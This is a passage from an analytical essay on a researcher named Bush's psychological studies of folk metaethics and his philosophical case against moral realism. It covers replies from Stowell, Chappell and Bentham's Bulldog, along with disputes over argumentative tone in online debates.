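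This is a reasonable defence of the ratings in Studies 1 to 3, but it doesn't show that participants were reacting to relativism. They may have taken "each can be correct according to their own moral standards" as a promise to respect other people's opinions, and "only one correct answer" as arrogance. Neither reading follows from the metaethical positions, since a relativist's own standards may require silencing everyone who disagrees, and an objectivist can be unsure who has the correct answer.

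In a supplementary study, Moss and colleagues repeated Study 2 with respondents who explicitly said that their view applied to all moral issues. Even so, 42% of participants thought that at least one of the two respondents' views applied only to some. Excluding these participants didn't change the results, so this mistake didn't produce the effect. But the remaining participants could still have misunderstood the view itself.

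The defence doesn't extend to Studies 4 and 5, where the researchers used the disagreement question to measure participants' own stances. Bush and Moss had criticised that use. If people say "both can be correct" to mean that reasonable people disagree, Study 4 shows that they know when it is diplomatic to say so, which is less surprising than a finding about their metaethics.

Bush and Moss attributed the link between perceived consensus and objectivist answers to misreading, while the later paper attributes it to signalling. Both explanations could be right, because admitting that reasonable people disagree is a way to signal tolerance. But in that case people's answers would vary with how accommodating they want to seem, and there might be no pluralism about moral truth to explain. That would fit Bush's hypothesis that most people have no particular metaethical position.

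Moss and colleagues recommend trying a wider variety of prompts. A useful prompt would describe a respondent who says there is one correct answer but that he may not have it. If people still judged him intolerant, objectivism itself would be the more likely cause.

### Donors who try to do the most good

Bush's research has also found that how people choose charities affects their reputation. In *Does maximizing good make people look bad?*, Montealegre, Bush and colleagues (2025) compared "deliberators", who weigh the cost-effectiveness of charities, with "empathizers", who empathise with the recipients. Across seven studies, participants saw deliberators as less moral and less desirable as social partners than empathizers. People accurately anticipated these judgments. When the researchers highlighted reputational concerns, participants became more likely to donate to causes that evoked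 more empathy but were less cost-effective.

Reputational concerns changed people's choices here, unlike in Study 5, though the choices were about donations and not about moral truth. Observers may have some reason to prefer empathizers, because someone who gives out of sympathy might be more likely to help a friend in trouble than someone who first compares costs. But that doesn't make empathizers better at choosing charities, and donors who want to look like good friends may end up helping fewer people.

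## The public case against moral realism and the replies to it

Bush's case against realism rests on philosophical argument, because surveys of what people believe about morality can't show whether there are moral facts. He laid out most of the case in the January 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, where he called his position metaethical quietism.

A quietist about a philosophical issue thinks that it comes from confused language or concepts and dissolves once people say clearly what they mean. Bush's example is the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means something a listener perceives, and once that is clear there is nothing left to argue about. He expects the dispute over moral realism to dissolve too, because he thinks that realists' claims, once spelled out, are either unimportant or impossible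 to make sense of.

### Why he rejects the usual forms of antirealism

Bush rejects relativism, error theory and non-cognitivism because each makes a single claim about what all moral sentences mean, and he thinks ordinary moral talk is neither uniform nor determinate. He would accept it as uniform enough if an error theorist could show that 99% of people were trying to report stance-independent facts.

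Greenberg suggested that philosophers might be interested in only one kind of moral talk, not in everything people say with moral words. Bush replied that anyone can stipulate this, but that it would be strange to focus on one kind if it turned out to make up 2% of moral talk.

Error theory also claims that there are no stance-independent moral facts, whatever ordinary speakers mean. Bush agrees. Realist philosophers certainly mean to refer to such facts, so he could be an error theorist about them alone. But error theorists think they understand the realist's claim and that it is false, while Bush doubts that non-naturalists have said anything clear enough to be false.

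His quietism extends to the word "moral". Some people say moral concerns are about harm and happiness, while others emphasise fairness, and Bush sees no principled way to decide who is right. Greenberg objected that thinking someone is bad feels quite different from thinking they have made a social blunder. Bush answered that the features Americans might associate with moral rules don't all occur together in other cultures, where people attach some of them to what Americans would call conventions. He suggested that some societies may have no moral category, and mentioned research on Mongolians, though he said he couldn't confirm it because he doesn't speak the language.

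Variation of this kind doesn't show that the distinction is empty, since people also disagree about where a hill becomes a mountain. Realists could even give up the word "moral" and still say that there are things everyone should do, whatever their goals. To answer them, Bush needs an objection to this use of "should".

Bush may no longer call his view quietism. Embrace The Void billed its later interview with him as being about moral antirealism, and he described himself as an antirealist, an empiricist and a pragmatist in a June 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. The name could always mislead, because other quietists in metaethics are realists. *"Pragmatist quietism" in metaethics*, a 2023 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes Andrew Sepielli's view that morality is objective but "neither requires nor admits of a foundation". Sepielli's quietism is about what supports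 moral facts, whereas Bush wants to stop asking whether moral facts exist.

### Moral facts that make no practical difference

Naturalists identify moral facts with more familiar facts. Suppose these are facts about what promotes cooperation within groups. Bush already accepts that there are such facts, and he can't see what changes when someone adds that they are the moral facts. A person could accept all of them without acting any differently, because a descriptive fact doesn't by itself oblige anyone to act. Bush calls this the triviality objection, which he says is fairly standard.

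Bush objects that naturalists change the subject, not that a theory must be false if he wouldn't care about the facts it describes. He thought the question was what we should do, and they answer with a description. In the 2025 debate he compared this to defining "God" as a particular chair and concluding that God exists. When a commenter asked whether he really thought naturalists were just making up definitions, Bush said he didn't, but that a theory which only relabels familiar facts is trivial in the same way.

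A naturalist can reply that facts don't have to move everyone. Arsenic is poisonous even if someone with no wish to stay alive can ignore all of medicine. Moral facts would likewise matter to people who care about cooperation or suffering, which is most people. Bush could accept nearly all of this. He thinks mathematics is valuable because it serves our purposes, and he said he might also find a moral system designed to serve our purposes non-trivial, though he would be an antirealist about it. But he denies that calling the facts "moral" gives anyone a further reason to act on them.

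In another blog post, *Why I don't believe in subjectivism* (2025), Stowell tries to show that a naturalist can offer more than a label. His starting point is close to Bush's, since he rejects irreducible normative properties and thinks "should" picks out the action that best furthers some goal. But he also holds that pain is bad whatever anyone judges, including the person in pain. He draws on the philosopher Sharon Rawlette, who argues that badness is part of what pain feels like. If she is right, philosophers haven't simply stipulated that pain is bad.

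This may be the best answer to the triviality objection, although it explains why people avoid their own pain better than why they should care about a stranger's. Stowell faces this difficulty when discussing Hitler. On Stowell's preferred reading of "should", if Hitler's ultimate goals required genocide, it is false that Hitler shouldn't have committed it. Stowell responds that Hitler's goals rested on misunderstandings about race and human flourishing, but that response wouldn't apply to someone who was cruel and well informed.

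The triviality objection also raises a problem for Bush's confidence in antirealism. He wrote in the debate that he was more than 99% sure of it. A commenter pointed out that "red things are red" is trivial and true, and asked how Bush could be so sure if some form of naturalism might be trivially true too. On the usual definition, that would make moral realism true. Bush replied that he tends to argue that every version of realism is trivial, false or unintelligible, and that he wouldn't necessarily insist that naturalism is false. He mainly wants to reject facts that have authority over people regardless of their goals. His 99% confidence makes sense for the claim that there are no such facts, but it is too high for the claim that every theory called realism is false.

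### "You either get it or you don't"

Non-naturalists do say that moral facts have this authority, but Bush objects that they can't explain what it is. If he asks what it means for murder to be wrong, they may say that you shouldn't murder, whatever your goals. If he asks what "shouldn't" means, they say that you have a reason not to, and that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. If he asks what "counts in favour" means, they say that the concept is primitive, so nobody can break it down further.

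Bush accepts that his failure to understand a concept doesn't make it meaningless. But he says realists might be confused, and their terms might seem meaningful to them only because each leads to another. Or the concept might be genuine and he might lack it. He doesn't know how anyone could tell which is the case, and he thinks realists don't either. Without a test, people could defend any nonsense by calling it a primitive concept.

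Bush explains a reason as a relation between a goal and a means of achieving it, without relying on a primitive notion of reasons. If he drinks water because he is thirsty, his reason is that drinking serves his goal of quenching his thirst. Realists may say that a hot stove's power to burn your hand gives you a reason to pull away. Bush says he would pull away because it hurts and he doesn't want to be hurt. He imagines a creature that likes fire and has every interest in touching the stove, and thinks it would make no sense to say that the creature should pull away.

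Realists have a good reply to the demand for definitions. Explanations have to stop somewhere, or they will go in a circle or continue forever, so every theory has some concepts it can't define. Bush's account relies on the concept of a goal, and he would eventually have to stop explaining that too. But we can at least teach someone what a goal is by pointing to what people pursue and how they react when they fail.

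Realists could also compare Bush to a person born blind, who would be wrong to conclude that "red" is an empty word. But a blind person can test whether sighted people are detecting something by having several of them separately sort the same objects by colour, since their piles will nearly match. Realists might propose a similar test for moral reasons, but their agreement that torture is wrong could come from detecting a reason or from a shared hatred of torture. So this test doesn't provide what Bush asked for, but it doesn't show that the realist's concept is empty either. Bush's argument gives better grounds for suspecting that the concept is meaningless than for concluding that it is.

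### Should we believe what the evidence supports?

In the 2025 debate, the philosopher Richard Chappell posed a harder challenge to Bush, arguing that justified goals are no more mysterious than justified beliefs. Most of us think people shouldn't believe things against the evidence, and we don't mean only that they would dislike the results. If that "should" is acceptable, it is unclear why the moral "should" isn't.

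Peter Wildeford, another participant, answered that belief has a built-in goal of representing reality accurately. "You should believe this" would mean that believing it serves accuracy. Chappell replied with the philosophers' word "grue", which describes things that are either green and first observed before some date, or blue and not observed before then. If the date is 2030, every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. Two people who want only the truth could therefore expect different colours from the emeralds found after 2030. Chappell thinks it is plainly more reasonable to expect green, and that the goal of accuracy doesn't explain why. Wildeford called this a "highly effective reply" and accepted that reasonable belief is relative to goals too.

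Bush rejects the "should" in both cases. He wrote that goals are just facts about people, and that calling one goal more rational than another is like calling one person's birthday more rational than another's. Another commenter described a person who wants to eat every apple he sees but refuses one in front of him. Bush wouldn't accept even that this person ought to have eaten the apple, at least until someone told Bush what "ought" meant.

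This is consistent, but it limits how Bush can criticize realists. He can still say that they are mistaken, because whether a belief is true is separate from whether anyone ought to hold it. But he can't say that they ought to give up their belief, except in the sense that doing so would serve their goals. *Realism and Rationality*, a post aimed at the online rationalist community, similarly argues that rejecting normative realism is in tension with some of that community's core interests.

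The parallel with belief also matters for evolutionary debunking. Bush points out that anyone who doubts moral realism but wants to stay a realist about norms of belief needs to know exactly what evolved. If natural selection produced a single capacity for thinking about what one should do, an argument that undermines moral beliefs may also undermine norms of belief. In a 2016 chapter, Bush, Millhouse and Moss discuss how an antirealist could respond. Bush's later objections to realism don't need a debunking argument, because the origin of a belief matters little if nobody can say what the belief means.

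### How much do intuitions count?

The debate began on 24 June 2025, when Bentham's Bulldog (2025), who writes the blog Bentham's Newsletter under that pseudonym, defended realism in *Debate*. He argued mainly that antirealism is deeply counterintuitive. If "torture is wrong" isn't stance-independently true, he wrote, then it must be false, neither true nor false, or true only because of what someone thinks, and none of these seems right to him.

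His list leaves out Bush's suggestion that ordinary moral sentences may not involve a definite claim of any of these kinds. Some of his other arguments also don't address Bush's position. He points out that "Is abortion wrong?" makes sense while "Go Dodgers?" doesn't, so moral sentences can't simply be cheers. That is a problem for non-cognitivists. He also says that moral facts are no weirder than fields or mathematical facts, but Bush's complaint is that he doesn't know what non-naturalists are talking about.

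The argument about reasons does apply to Bush. Bentham's Bulldog describes someone who wants to eat a car, knowing it will hurt and he won't enjoy it. If reasons depend on what we care about, this person isn't being irrational, which Bentham's Bulldog considers "completely nuts". Bush accepted much the same conclusion about his fire-loving creature. He could add that real people who want to do something painful nearly always have other goals that it would frustrate, so we can usually call them foolish by their own standards. But if the car-eater has no such goals, Bush has to say that the car-eater is making no mistake, and many people will count this against Bush's view.

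How much it counts depends on the role of intuitions. Many realists accept phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it unless you have good reason to doubt it. Bentham's Bulldog compares intuitions to seeing a table. You might be hallucinating, but without a sign of that, you should believe the table is there. He asks how critics of intuition know that there is an external world, or that a contradiction can't be true, without relying on how things seem.

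This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects intuitions altogether, but Bush's answer in the debate was more specific. He said he isn't sure that people have "seemings" of the sort philosophers describe, but if he has any about this, they favour antirealism. He finds few things more obvious than that it makes no sense to call some goals more correct than others. Under the principle, then, Bush and the realist both start with some justification, and neither has given the other a reason to switch.

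A realist could try to break the tie by showing that nearly everyone shares the realist intuition, just as nearly everyone would see the table. Existing surveys of nonphilosophers don't show this. Bush's psychological research therefore helps his philosophical case, but only against realists who appeal to common sense. A realist who trusts the intuition because it survives careful reflection could accept that most people lack it.

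### Is it wrong to torture babies for fun?

Realists often ask antirealists whether torturing babies is wrong. If antirealists say yes, realists may take it as an admission that there are objective moral facts. If they say no, they sound as if they are fine with torturing babies. Bush calls this normative entanglement, because the moral question contains a hidden metaethical one. In the title of his Substack post about it, he presents the term as a new name for an old rhetorical trick.

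The remedy is to ask separately whether Bush opposes torturing babies and whether torturing babies is wrong independently of everyone's attitudes and standards. He can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The second answer doesn't weaken the first, just as a person can detest a piece of music without thinking there are objective facts about musical taste.

Some realists make the metaethical question explicit. Bentham's Bulldog defined stance-independence before he appealed to the wrongness of torture, so his readers knew what they were judging. His wording can still mislead, though. He wrote that it seems weird to think "what makes it wrong to torture people is what someone thinks about it", which may sound as if torture would become acceptable if people changed their minds. But an antirealist who imagines a world where everyone enjoys torture can still condemn that world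 by their own present standards.

Some forms of relativism don't allow this answer. Stowell distinguishes agent relativism, on which right and wrong depend on individual standards, from appraiser relativism, on which people who call something wrong mean that they disapprove of it. If the relevant standards are those of the person acting, a torturer who approves of torture does nothing wrong. That is a moral verdict, and critics can fairly hold it against the theory. An appraiser relativist can condemn the torturer whatever the torturer thinks.

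Bush claims that antirealism by itself has no normative implications, including about whom to help or what to forbid. He has argued on the forum that two cultural relativists from the same culture could sensibly argue about which policy better fits that culture's standards, and that antirealists can care about things they will never experience, including events after their death. He also wrote that he wouldn't care about objective goods if they existed. In the 2023 interview, he said that philosophers could instead work on norms and institutions that serve people with different values, since there are facts about how to do this well or badly.

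He seems to be right as a point of logic, but antirealism removes one criticism that realists want to make. If someone has cruel goals and knows all the ordinary facts, an antirealist can oppose them, try to change their mind or lock them up, but can't say that they have overlooked a fact about which goals are worth having. Chappell thinks the most important disagreements are about which standards are really warranted. Bush thinks we lose nothing we needed, because "we can do things because we want to".

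### The complaint about tone

In the 2025 debate, Bush mainly responded by linking to two long Substack posts, *Moral Realist Quackery* and *Bentham's Blunder*, and saying that the new defence mostly repeated one he had already rebutted. Michael Dickens, another participant, replied that he hadn't read the first post because the word "quackery" and an insulting opening line made him expect an unfair treatment. He advised Bush to skip the insults if he wanted to persuade people like Dickens.

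Moss also joined the discussion, saying he strongly preferred to argue dispassionately and "hyper-charitably", but that what Bush was responding to mattered. An earlier post by Bentham's Bulldog had described cultural relativism as a view accepted only by "Philosophically Illiterate Gender Studies Majors". Bush cited this heading in his defence, along with a passage from *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* that associates antirealism with "crazy conclusions". He said antirealists receive most of the unfair treatment, and invited anyone who thought his post unfair to point out where.

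Bush had been provoked, and a rude post can still represent an opponent accurately. But Dickens's advice was about persuasion, and Bush had lost at least one reader before his arguments began. He was more generous elsewhere in the same discussion. When a commenter suggested that Bentham's Bulldog was defining "morally correct" as whatever agreed with his own intuitions, Bush said this was inaccurate because his opponent was treating intuitions as a way to learn about moral facts. He also said that most naturalists had thought about their positions much more than he had and would probably correct parts of his description of them.
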